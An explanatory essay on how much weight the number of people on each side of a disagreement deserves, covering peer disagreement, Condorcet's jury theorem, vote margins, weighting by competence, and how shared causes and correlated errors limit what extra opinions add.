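# Counting Disagreeing People: Numbers, Dependence and Consensus

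## Why other people's opinions count as evidence

People who cannot settle a question of fact for themselves often ask others, who often disagree. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and reasonable belief, and probability theory both address what to believe in such cases. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding how much weight to give the number of people on each side. Polls, open letters and surveys provide such counts for experts on climate change, medicines and, more recently, the dangers of artificial intelligence. The Marquis de Condorcet gave one answer in 1785 with his jury theorem, according to which a majority of fairly reliable judges becomes more reliable as the number of judges grows. Later writers have found many ways in which a large crowd can provide little more information than a few of its members.

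Suppose a woman who lives below a volcano wants to know whether it will erupt within the year, but she cannot read a seismograph. Of five volcanologists who know the mountain, three tell her yes and two tell her no. Zach Barnett starts from the same split among experts in *Belief Dependence* (2019). He points out that nearly everyone should grant that opinions carry some weight for a person who has nothing else to go on. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), Thomas Kelly explains why by comparing opinions to litmus paper. A strip that turns red is evidence of acid because red strips and acids reliably go together. In the same way, if rain follows 80 percent of a forecaster's predictions of rain, her prediction is evidence of rain.

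### From an opinion to a number

Probability theory can measure this force. A person's *credence* in a claim is her degree of confidence in it, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). *Odds* express the same thing as a ratio: divide the credence by one minus the credence, so that 0.5 becomes 1 to 1 and 0.75 becomes 3 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a credence, then comes down to one multiplication:

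new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

*Competence* is the probability that a person judges a yes-or-no question correctly. A volcanologist with competence 0.7 says yes with probability 0.7 if an eruption is coming and with probability 0.3 if it isn't. Her yes therefore multiplies the odds of an eruption by a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and her no multiplies them by 3/7. If the woman below the volcano began with a credence of 0.5, one yes raises her odds from 1:1 to 7:3, which is a credence of 0.7. If she began at 0.1, because the mountain erupts about once in ten years, one yes raises her odds from 1:9 to 7:27, which is a credence of only 0.21. So a yes from an expert who is right 70 percent of the time makes a claim 70 percent likely only for a listener who started at even odds.

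Using a single figure for competence also assumes that the expert is as good at recognising a coming eruption as a quiet year, but many experts lean towards one answer. A nervous volcanologist might say yes before 95 percent of eruptions and also in 40 percent of quiet years. Her yes would then multiply the odds of an eruption by about 2.4, while her no would divide them by 12 because she rarely says no before an eruption.

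To combine several opinions by multiplying, the listener needs them to be *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the truth of the matter is fixed, learning one person's opinion gives her no further information about another's. Barnett takes two students, Beth and Chad, who each answer five questions in six correctly, and notes that they will give the same answer at least two thirds of the time simply because both are good, so this agreement is no sign of dependence. But suppose their teacher explains some topics well and others badly. Then learning that Beth got a question right makes it more likely that the topic was well taught, and so more likely that Chad got it right too. In that case their answers are not conditionally independent, even though neither student copied.

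Where the condition holds, agreement is strong evidence. Starting from even odds, Beth's answer alone gives a credence of 5/6, about 0.83. If Chad answers independently, the probability that both are right is 25/36 and the probability that both are wrong is 1/36, so their agreement raises the credence to 25/26, about 0.96. Each answer multiplies the odds by 5. The same method applies to the volcano case, assuming that all five experts have competence 0.7 and judge independently given the truth. Three yeses and two noes multiply the odds by 7/3 three times and by 3/7 twice, which leaves a single factor of 7/3, so a woman who starts from even odds should end with a credence of 0.7. Five yeses would have raised it to nearly 0.99.

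### Peers who disagree

Most of the philosophical literature on disagreement is about people like the volcanologists. One of them has studied the data and reached a view, then finds that a colleague with the same data has reached the opposite one. If the colleague is her *epistemic peer*, roughly someone with the same evidence who is equally reliable on questions of this kind, she has no obvious reason to prefer her own answer.

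Philosophers define a peer in several ways. Barnett uses David Christensen's distinction between accuracy peers, who are equally likely to be right, and rationality peers, who are equally likely to reason well. A student who regularly makes two errors that cancel out may be the accuracy peer of a student who makes none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) also distinguishes between regarding someone as a peer in general and regarding them as a peer in the event of a disagreement. Danny and Janice have often differed over mathematics homework and have been right equally often, so when they next differ, Danny should think her as likely to be right as he is. By contrast, someone who is very sure that global warming is happening may think a friend just as likely to judge the matter correctly, and so expect her to agree. If she disagreed, he would conclude that she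 had made a mistake.

On the *equal weight view*, which Christensen, Adam Elga and Richard Feldman defend to varying degrees, a person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as her own. Christensen's example is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen holds that each should now be about as confident in the other's figure as in their own. The view normally includes a rule against using the disputed reasoning to discount the peer, because otherwise anyone could dismiss a dissenter simply for disagreeing.

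Kelly thinks the equal weight view discards evidence. Suppose two peers study the same material, which in fact supports a credence of 0.2, and one arrives at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. The peer who read the evidence correctly has to move as far as the one who misread it, and the evidence plays no part in the calculation. On Kelly's *total evidence view*, what the two should believe depends on both the original evidence and the conclusions each of them drew from it. Kelly grants that the better reasoner cannot be sure she is the better one, but denies that good reasoning is therefore worth no more than bad. Much of the dispute is about whether the quality of a person's reasoning can affect what she ought to believe when she can't fully judge that quality herself.

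The woman below the volcano doesn't need to take a side in this dispute, because she has no interpretation of the seismograph to defend. Barnett deliberately asks his question from the position of an outsider like her.

### One against many, and many against one

Jennifer Lackey (2008), in *A Justificationist View of Disagreement's Epistemic Significance*, calls philosophers *nonconformists* if they think a person can reasonably keep her belief when a peer rejects it, and *conformists* if they think she cannot. In *What should we do when we disagree?*, Lackey (2010) presents a puzzle for each camp about disagreements among more than two people.

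The puzzle of one against many is a problem for nonconformists, who hold that a person may stand firm against a peer who disagrees. If she may stand firm against one, it is hard to see why she would ever have to yield to a hundred. In Kelly's version, a mathematician correctly proves a conjecture and shows the proof to a colleague, who declares it unsound. She consults the rest of the profession one by one, and everyone agrees that it is unsound. She clearly ought to lose confidence, although the proof is good. But if she could give the first verdict no weight, she would be just as confident when she heard the second and could ignore that too, and so on for all the rest. Kelly concludes that even the first verdict must count for something.

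Conformists face the puzzle of many against one. If one dissenting peer is enough to make a person give up her belief, the dissenter seems to have the same power even when many other peers share that belief, which gives the dissenter far too much influence. This does happen if she simply splits the difference with each peer she meets. Suppose she has credence 0.9 and meets two peers at 0.9, then a dissenter at 0.1. She ends at 0.5. If she had met the dissenter first, she would have moved to 0.5, then 0.7, then 0.8, even though the evidence is the same.

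A conformist can avoid the problem by averaging all four credences at once, which gives 0.7 in either order. But averaging doesn't let agreement strengthen a belief. Ten peers at 0.7 average to 0.7, even if each started at even odds and reached 0.7 on separate evidence, so that their combined evidence justifies more than 0.999. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article has a similar weakness, because it says that agreement should probably raise a person's confidence provided that those who agree are more confident than she was. Beth and Chad are a counterexample, since each one's opinion justifies a credence of 0.83 alone and the two together justify 0.96.

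Lackey's own solution makes the required change in a belief depend on how well justified the belief was beforehand. If a colleague says over coffee that two and two are not four, a person can reasonably conclude that something is wrong with him, because she knows more about her own state (that she is sober, attentive and sincere) than about his. This private knowledge explains one dissenter fairly well but a hundred poorly, since all of them would have to be drunk or joking. Christensen objects that strong prior justification doesn't always make it reasonable to dismiss even one peer. If a man adds up the numbers on his ticket in a million-ticket lottery and says he has won, his friends should not conclude that he can't add, even though he was almost certain to lose.

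Kelly answers both puzzles by arguing that each additional peer who reaches a view independently increases the share of the total evidence that consists of people's opinions rather than the original data. The data may still dominate with one or two peers, but with enough peers the opinions swamp the data "into virtual insignificance", and the total evidence view and the equal weight view give nearly the same credences. Kelly accepts the uncomfortable consequence that if a large number of generally reliable people all independently committed the same fallacy, it would typically be reasonable for them to believe the conclusion after comparing notes.

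The odds calculation behaves in much the same way. Suppose a volcanologist's own reading of the data justifies a credence of 0.99 in an eruption, and she meets dissenters of competence 0.7 whose errors are independent of one another and of hers. One dissenter lowers her credence to about 0.98, three to 0.89, five to 0.59 and ten to 0.02. She follows the same policy throughout, and each dissenter lowers her odds by the same factor. A lone dissenter among many equally competent supporters cancels out one of them.

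Kelly and the sum seem to disagree in one case. He holds that if a very large number of independent peers split evenly, everybody should move towards 0.5, whereas in the sum the yeses and noes cancel and the volcanologist stays at 0.99. But her 0.99 comes from her own reading of the same data that the others have read. A hundred independent experts of competence 0.7 would split fifty-fifty on only about one question in 77,000. If they do, the more likely explanation is that nobody reads this kind of data well, and she has no good reason to think she is an exception.

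A few philosophers deny that numbers matter this much. On the *right reasons view*, a person who has responded correctly to the original evidence may keep her belief whatever others think. Kelly (2006) asked whether one can rationally hold a belief that people over whom one has no discernible advantage reject, and he defended a view of this kind, which he later gave up. The view implies that a person could reasonably hold out against every peer and every superior she has, and many philosophers find that unacceptable. In Christensen's example, someone thinks casually about a claim for ten minutes and accepts it, then learns that a thousand people, most of them cleverer and better informed, have thought long and hard about it and have independently and unanimously rejected it. It is hard to maintain that she may keep her belief.

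The two camps agree that opinions must be independent to count for much. Elga, a conformist, holds that a further opinion should move a person only so far as she counts it as independent of those she has already considered. He thought this uncontroversial, though Lackey later contested it. Kelly concludes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence." He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen could not believe this was an accident. Kelly argues that a student may be right to trust a good teacher, and may even be more reliable for doing so, but that the student's belief then adds no evidence to the teacher's.

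Kelly's independence mainly means that people have not influenced one another or drawn on common sources of opinion. Conditional independence is stricter, because volcanologists who have never met may all have relied on the same faulty seismograph, and then they will tend to be wrong together.

### Number, reliability and dependence

A headcount gives only the number of people on each side. It doesn't measure how reliable each person is or how much their opinions depend on one another. Barnett treats reliability and dependence separately because equally reliable people can be dependent or independent. A change in number, reliability or dependence can reverse the conclusion about the volcano.

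Suppose the experts are still independent and still split three to two in favor of yes, but those who say yes have competence 0.6 and those who say no have 0.8. The three yeses each multiply the odds of an eruption by 1.5, or about 3.4 in all, and the two noes each divide them by 4, or 16 in all. If the woman starts from even odds, her credence in an eruption falls to about 0.17, and she should side with the minority. But she has to estimate the experts' competence without being an expert herself. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed five things for a novice to look at: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Checking whether other experts agree is another headcount, so it needs the same scrutiny as the first.

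Suppose all five experts again have a competence of 0.7, but two of the three who say yes never looked at the data and only repeat what the third told them. The three yeses then contribute a single factor of 7/3, against two factors of 3/7 from the noes. The woman's credence in an eruption is 0.3, although a majority of the experts still say one is coming.

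## How majorities grow more reliable with numbers

Condorcet's 1785 essay was about how often a group that decides by majority vote reaches the right decision. His theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that all voters have the same competence, *p*, meaning the probability that a voter is right, and that *p* is greater than one half. It also assumes that their votes are independent, so that one voter's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is right. (Independence conditional on which answer is correct guarantees this if the voters are equally good at recognising either answer.) Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to have a correct majority, and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. The theorem compares only groups with an odd number of members, to avoid ties.

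The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. Under the two premises, the votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the right answer with probability *p*, so the share of correct votes tends to get closer to *p* as the group grows. With a competence of 0.6 and 10,000 voters, for example, the share almost always lies between 0.585 and 0.615. Since *p* is greater than one half, the majority in a very large group is almost certainly correct.

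Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems* (2020), note that the first conclusion is harder to prove. The reason for it becomes visible when two voters join a group of odd size. They can change the outcome only if the group was split by a single vote and both of them vote with the minority. Sometimes they overturn a correct majority and sometimes they rescue a wrong one. If the group had 2*k* + 1 members, and *C* is the number of ways of choosing *k* of them, the net gain in the probability of a correct majority is

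gain = *C* × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^(*k*+1) × (2*p* − 1)

Going from one voter of competence 0.6 to three raises the accuracy by 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, from 0.6 to 0.648. The next two voters add about 0.035. The gains shrink but stay positive as long as 2*p* − 1 is positive, meaning that the voters do better than a fair coin.

The table gives the probability that the majority is right for several group sizes and levels of competence.

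| Voters | Competence 0.4 | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 1,001 | below 0.001 | 0.74 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 10,001 | below 0.001 | 0.98 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

A majority vote among a hundred people who are each right 60 percent of the time is about as reliable as one among ten thousand who are each right 51 percent of the time. If each person is right less than half the time, every added pair of voters makes the majority less reliable, and a large group is almost certain to be wrong. If each is right exactly half the time, the size of the group makes no difference.

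### The margin between the two sides

The table gives the probability of a correct majority before anyone has voted. A person who is trying to learn from a vote has a different problem, because she can see how many people took each side and wants to know how likely the larger side is to be right. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives the answer from the classic premises. Suppose *h* people say yes and *k* say no. If the claim is true, the probability of this particular pattern of votes is *p*^*h* × (1 − *p*)^*k*. If it is false, the probability is (1 − *p*)^*h* × *p*^*k*. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

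likelihood ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)]^(*h* − *k*)

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sides, because each no cancels a yes. A vote of 12 to 10 is therefore exactly as strong as a vote of 2 to 0. With a competence of 0.6, both multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. List compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously for guilt with a jury of 1,000 that votes for it by 507 to 493. The formula favours the larger jury, whose margin is 14 instead of 12, though most people would trust the unanimous one more. List also quotes Condorcet's translators, who report that he gave majorities as a number of votes, not a fraction, in most of his later work.

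Condorcet's formula assumed even odds before the vote. List adds the starting credence, which can matter a great deal. Suppose a court begins with a credence of 0.001 that the defendant is guilty, the jurors have a competence of 0.6, and the court will convict only at a credence of 0.99. It then needs a margin of at least 29 votes for guilt. A jury of 12 could never convict, whereas a jury of 600 could convict by 315 to 285, a majority of 52.5 percent. If the court instead required a fixed proportion, such as two thirds, a huge jury would almost never convict even a guilty defendant, because the share of correct votes would settle near 0.6.

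The margin rule can give results that are hard to believe. Suppose a thousand people of competence 0.6 vote 520 to 480 that a claim is true. The margin is 40, and 1.5 to the 40th power is about 11 million. Someone who started at even odds should now put the odds that the claim is true at about 11 million to one, although nearly half of the voters reject it.

The arithmetic is right, so at least one of the premises must be wrong. If the claim were true, about 600 of the thousand should have voted for it, give or take 30, and the probability of a vote of exactly 520 to 480 would be about 1 in 19 million. If the claim were false, only about 400 should have voted for it, and the probability of the same vote would be about 1 in 200 trillion. The figure of 11 million to one is the ratio of these two tiny probabilities. Such a vote is a better reason to doubt that the voters are independent and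 have a competence of 0.6 than to be almost certain of the claim. The voters may be less competent than she supposed, or a shared influence may have led many of them to vote the same way.

Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, argue that a majority's reliability appears to depend only on its margin because competence is treated as a fixed number, the same for either answer. In their model the jurors' competence is unknown, with every value from 0.5 to 1 equally likely at the start, and the vote is evidence about competence as well as about the claim. A near-even split therefore suggests that the question is hard and the jurors are less competent on it. Suppose a jury of 10 votes unanimously and a jury of 100 votes 56 to 44. By the margin rule the larger jury is more reliable, since its margin is 12 rather than 10. In their model the claim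 has a probability of 0.9995 after the unanimous vote and only 0.88 after the divided one.

The same calculation for the vote of 520 to 480 gives a probability of about 0.90, or odds of roughly nine to one instead of 11 million to one. If the margin stays at 40 while the group grows, the probability falls towards one half. A majority remains convincing in ever larger groups only if its margin grows faster than the square root of the number of voters, because chance variation in the count grows at about that rate. Romeijn and Atkinson still assume that the votes are independent, but they concede that unanimity in a small jury might come from groupthink rather than skill.

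The margin rule also fails if voters are better at recognising one answer than the other. The nervous volcanologist's yes multiplies the odds of an eruption by only about 2.4, while her no divides them by 12, so a yes and a no from people like her don't cancel. Two yeses and no noes multiply the odds by more than 5. Twelve yeses and ten noes have the same margin but divide the odds by nearly two million, because people who almost always say yes before an eruption would hardly produce ten noes if one were coming. List proves that if voters recognise a true claim more easily than a false one, a fixed margin in favour of the claim counts for less as the group grows, and in a large enough group it becomes evidence against the claim. If they recognise a false claim more easily, a fixed margin counts for more as the group grows.

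### Voters of unequal skill

Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* (1984), call the premise that everyone is equally competent "highly unrealistic". When competence varies, a larger group may be less reliable than a smaller one. If two people with a competence of 0.6 join a volcanologist with a competence of 0.9 and the three decide by majority, they are right only 79 percent of the time, since the two weaker judges can outvote her. It takes 41 people of competence 0.6 to do as well by majority vote as she does alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, majorities can become steadily less reliable as a group grows, approaching the reliability of a coin toss, if each newcomer is less competent than the last and competence falls quickly towards one half.

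Very large groups are still almost certain to be right if everyone's competence is above some fixed level greater than one half, such as 0.51, or if the average competence settles above one half as the group grows. In both cases, though, each increase in size is no longer guaranteed to help. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that the guarantee returns if the members of every group come at random from one pool of people who all do better than chance, because the members of a larger group are then no weaker on average than those of a smaller one.

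A better remedy is to stop counting everyone equally. Each independent vote still multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), with *p* now the voter's own competence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is to give each voter the weight

weight = log [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

and to choose the side with the greater total, if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes is right more often. With natural logarithms, a competence of 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, 0.7 has 0.85, 0.8 has 1.39 and 0.9 has 2.20. One judge of competence 0.9 therefore outweighs five judges of competence 0.6 but not six. One judge of competence 0.6 is worth about ten of competence 0.51. In the earlier volcano split, the three yeses at 0.6 weigh 1.22 and the two noes at 0.8 weigh 2.77, so the minority prevails.

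A person with a competence of exactly one half gets a weight of zero, and someone who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so her yes counts as a mild no. If everybody is equally competent, the weights are equal and the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote. To set the weights, the listener must know how competent each person is, which she seldom does. Simple majority voting ignores differences in skill, but it avoids the mistake of giving the most weight to someone who has merely impressed the listener.

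### More than two answers

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, extend the theorem to questions with more than two possible answers, using plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even if it has less than half of them. Each voter must be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, but she need not be right more than half the time. Suppose there are three possible explanations of a tremor, and each volcanologist picks the right one with probability 0.4 and each of the wrong ones with probability 0.3. If 1,001 such volcanologists vote independently, the right explanation wins more than 99.9 percent of the time.

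The result depends on how the question is asked. If the same people are asked whether the first explanation is right, yes or no, about 40 percent will say yes when it is and 30 percent when it isn't. Most will say no either way, so the majority will be wrong whenever the first explanation is true, although anyone who knew these percentages could work out the truth from the size of the minority.

The philosopher David Estlund raised a similar objection to the premise of competence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call the disjunction problem. Voters who choose between a road bridge and a footbridge may be good at picking the better one. If the choice is between one particular road bridge, with two lanes, plants and no street lights, and every other possible bridge, they will probably reject the particular one even when it is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of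 a panel of climate experts, who may easily recognise that global temperature will rise but will find it hard to recognise that it will rise by 2.3 degrees, because the evidence fits many nearby figures just as well. Dietrich and Spiekermann think that Estlund overstates the problem, since it arises only where one answer is much more specific than the other. Predictions often have this form, however, with one answer describing a particular event and the other covering everything else that might happen.

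### Can people be expected to beat a coin?

For a very large group, the theorem's result depends on whether competence is above or below one half, and the vote itself can't show which it is. The political theorist Robert Goodin and a co-author point out that if a large electorate of independent voters splits 60 to 40, their average competence must be either about 0.6 or about 0.4. Similarly, a split of 52 to 48 means a competence of about 0.52 or 0.48. In the vote of 520 to 480, a competence of 0.52 would make the odds about 25 to 1 in favour of the majority's answer, and 0.48 would make them 25 to 1 against it. The listener needs some reason from outside the vote to think that these people are more likely to be right than wrong.

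Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that competence below one half should not persist, because a person who discovers that she is usually wrong can become usually right by reversing all her judgments. To critics who object that nobody knows voters' exact competence, they reply that the theorem requires only that it exceed one half. Both arguments are sound but limited. The first works only for people who find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns the next day, but someone who predicts the consequences of a new technology over fifty years may never learn. As for the second, a person reading an actual vote needs to know how far competence exceeds one half. With 1,001 voters of competence 0.501, the majority is right only about 52 or 53 percent of the time.

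Competence also varies with the kind of question. People may be right about most yes-or-no questions, and even about most questions of guilt and innocence, and still be wrong about nearly every case of a certain type. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera's film. Jurors who are generally good at their task will convict him, and the few who get it right may just have been inattentive. A juror's overall record is a poor guide to how she will do in such a case, and she can't tell when she is facing one. Adding jurors who see the same film doesn't help, because their judgments are neither independent nor likely to be right.

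A forecaster can be right most of the time without being able to recognise rare events. Suppose a volcano erupts about once in ten years and a forecaster says every year that it will stay quiet. She is right about 90 percent of the time but never predicts an eruption. Her forecast is equally likely whether or not an eruption is coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand forecasters like her would add no evidence.

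Nobody has a record of predicting an event that has never happened, such as a mountain's first recorded eruption or a catastrophe caused by AI. The listener can only look at how the experts did on questions that seem similar, and judge how similar they are. If the experts understand the mechanism, as volcanologists understand how magma rises under such a mountain, she has some reason to think each expert is more likely to be right than wrong. If their theories are untested or the evidence fits both answers equally well, she is only assuming this, and adding more voters cannot confirm it.

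## How shared causes limit what extra voters add

Keeping voters apart doesn't make them independent, as the volcanologists with the same faulty seismograph showed. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, forbids them to talk to one another, and adopts the majority's view. But the advisers all read the same published data. If the banks' accounts make the banks look much healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will wrongly predict growth. The advisers will also tend to be wrong together if they all interpret the data with the same mistaken theory, or even if the weather gives them all headaches.

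The data, the theory and the weather are *common causes*, meaning that each shapes several people's opinions. Like the teaching Beth and Chad shared, they break conditional independence. If one adviser is mistaken, the published figures are more likely to be misleading, and the others are more likely to be mistaken too. A *private cause*, such as a quarrel at home, affects only one adviser's answer and gives no information about anyone else's.

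The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general rule in 1956. If several events coincide more often than chance would explain and none of them influences the others, they have a common cause, and they become independent once that cause is held fixed. So voters who don't communicate aren't necessarily independent. *Independence Revisited*, a chapter on the theorem's independence premise, adds that voters who influence one another could still be independent if the influences happened to cancel out, although Dietrich and Spiekermann think this almost never happens in a large group. Discussion can even reduce dependence if it weakens the effect of another common cause, such as the temperature of the room.

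### Fixed problems and variable problems

Both of Condorcet's premises can seem easy to defend. Judges in criminal courts get most cases right, so their competence exceeds one half. And once the evidence and the course of the trial are settled, nothing could link one judge's vote to another's if they don't look at each other's ballots, so their votes are independent.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, points out that this defence uses two different probabilities. The competence claim concerns a case drawn at random from all those a court might hear, while the independence claim concerns one particular case and its evidence. Each premise is plausible on one of these readings but fails, or can't be known to hold, on the other.

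If the case is fixed, only private causes, such as how well each judge slept, are left to chance, so the votes are independent. But the judges' competence on this case exceeds one half only if the evidence isn't misleading, as it would be if an innocent defendant had confessed to protect the real murderer. An observer can often see that the evidence points strongly to guilt and that nearly every judge will therefore vote to convict. She can then infer that their competence is close to 1 or close to 0, but she can't tell which without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. Dietrich adds that fixing the case may leave hardly anything to chance. If all the evidence is public and each judge responds only to evidence, each vote is settled in advance, and the votes are independent only in the trivial sense that none could have gone otherwise.

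Now suppose the case varies. Most cases don't involve misleading evidence, so it is reasonable to assume that voters have a competence above one half. But their votes are not independent. If the first 99 of 100 voters turn out to be wrong, the circumstances are probably misleading, and the hundredth voter is probably wrong too. If the votes were independent, as Condorcet assumed, we could learn nothing about the hundredth vote from the first 99.

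The woman below the volcano is in much the same position as someone facing a variable case, because she doesn't know whether this is one of the occasions when the instruments mislead everybody. She can reasonably think each volcanologist is more likely to be right than a coin toss, but she can't treat their errors as independent, so the theorem doesn't justify being nearly certain of what a large majority tells her.

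### A ceiling below certainty

Dietrich and Spiekermann change both premises and still get a theorem about large groups. They define the *decision problem* as the true answer together with all the common causes that affect the votes, and assume that the votes are independent given the whole problem, not just given the true answer. Competence then also depends on the problem. Each voter is right more than half the time on an easy problem and less than half the time on a misleading one. By the law of large numbers, the majority of a very large group is almost certainly right on any easy problem and almost certainly wrong on any misleading one. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority therefore approaches the share of problems that are easy, plus half the share on which voters do exactly as well as a coin.

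Suppose 80 percent of the problems a group faces are easy and 20 percent are misleading. Each voter has a 0.7 chance of being right on an easy problem and a 0.4 chance on a misleading one, so a single voter is right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64 percent of the time. The table gives the probability that a majority is right.

| Voters | Easy problems | Misleading problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
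| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.352 | 0.698 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.247 | 0.787 |
| 31 | 0.990 | 0.128 | 0.818 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | 0.020 | 0.804 |
| 1,001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 0.800 |

If voters who are each right 64 percent of the time were independent, a majority of 101 of them would be right about 99.8 percent of the time. Here, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. If misleading problems are equally common whichever answer is true, learning which side has the majority multiplies the odds in that side's favor by about 4, whether the crowd has a thousand voters or a million.

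Accuracy peaks at 31 voters and then falls slightly, because the two kinds of problem change at different speeds. With 31 voters the majority already gets 99 percent of the easy problems right and has almost nothing left to gain there, but on misleading problems it is still losing the occasional lucky success. Tilley (2014), in *N Angry Men*, worked out where the turning point lies when there are only two levels of competence, *p* on easy problems and *q* on misleading ones. If *a* is the share of easy problems, adding two voters to a group of *N* stops helping when

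(*N* + 1)/2 = log [(1 − *a*)(1 − 2*q*) / (*a*(2*p* − 1))] ÷ log [*p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))]

In the example this is log 0.125 ÷ log 0.875, or about 15.6, so *N* is about 30. Adding two voters therefore helps a group of 29 but harms a group of 31.

Under Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, larger groups are never worse, provided that each level of competence above one half is at least as common as the level equally far below it. The example violates this condition because competence is 0.4 on a fifth of the problems and 0.6 on none. If competence on the misleading problems were 0.3 instead, the condition would hold and accuracy would climb towards 0.8 without ever falling. Tilley's main objection to the condition is that making voters worse can make the theorem apply to them. He also shows that two natural substitutes fail. It isn't enough that easy problems outnumber misleading ones,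 nor that average competence exceeds one half, and the example meets both of these conditions.

The loss can be much greater than two points. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe economists who are right 99 percent of the time on half of all problems and 49 percent of the time on the other half. Overall, one economist is right 74 percent of the time, but a majority of 10,001 is right only about 51 percent of the time. Tilley's objection counts against the claim that bigger groups do better, but not against the ceiling, which depends only on the law of large numbers.

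In this model, adding voters cannot raise the ceiling, but making misleading problems easier does. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that if votes are independent only given the problem, discussion should be judged by whether it helps voters on questions they would otherwise get wrong. The same applies to education. For example, advisers who exchange evidence may discover that the banks' accounts are unreliable, and if this turns half of the misleading problems into easy ones, the ceiling rises from 0.8 to 0.9. On the classic premises, by contrast, discussion looks dangerous because it gives voters common causes, and education looks almost pointless because a large enough crowd is infallible anyway.

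### The effective number of opinions

The ceiling depends on how often everybody is misled at once, which an observer seldom knows. An observer can often more easily estimate how strongly people's errors go together, usually measured by the *correlation*, *r*. This is 0 if two people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same errors.

Suppose that *n* people each estimate a quantity, such as the height that a volcano's ash cloud will reach. Their errors average out to zero over many eruptions, each has the same variance *v* (the mean squared error, which measures how far off a person typically is), and any two people's errors have correlation *r*. The variance of a sum is the sum of the *n* variances, each equal to *v*, plus a term *rv* for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of people. Dividing the sum by *n* to get an average divides its variance by *n*², which gives

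variance of the average = (*v*/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If *m* independent people made estimates, the variance of their average would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of opinions*, the number of independent people whose average would be as accurate:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it. Even a modest correlation imposes a low limit.

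| People | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 20 | 5 | 2 |

When people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging a thousand estimates is about as accurate as averaging five independent ones. If each volcanologist's estimate of the ash cloud is typically off by 1,000 metres, the average of a hundred independent estimates would be off by about 100 metres. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be off by about 456 metres, and adding more volcanologists could not bring this below 447. Averaging cancels their private errors but not the error they share.

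Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for decision makers who consult several sources with normally distributed errors. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on that number "tend to be remarkably low". They also found that the value of each further source to someone who has to act on the information can drop rapidly, and that even unlimited dependent sources can be worth much less than knowing the truth.

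### Why the formula is only a guide for majorities

The formula gives the exact variance of an average. It also applies to yes-or-no votes, with a correct vote counted as 1 and a wrong vote as 0. There it measures how much the share of correct votes varies from one problem to the next. A majority's reliability depends on how often that share falls below one half, which the variance alone doesn't determine.

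In the example with 80 percent easy problems, votes are correlated only because everyone's competence rises and falls together. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the correlation as the variance of competence across problems divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average competence. Here that is 0.0144 ÷ 0.2304, or 0.0625, so the crowd is never equivalent to more than 16 independent voters. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a common method for converting an effective number of voters into a majority's accuracy, which treats the number of correct votes as normally distributed. For 16 effective voters of competence 0.64, this method gives about 0.88, but the majority of a large crowd in the example is right only 80 percent of the time.

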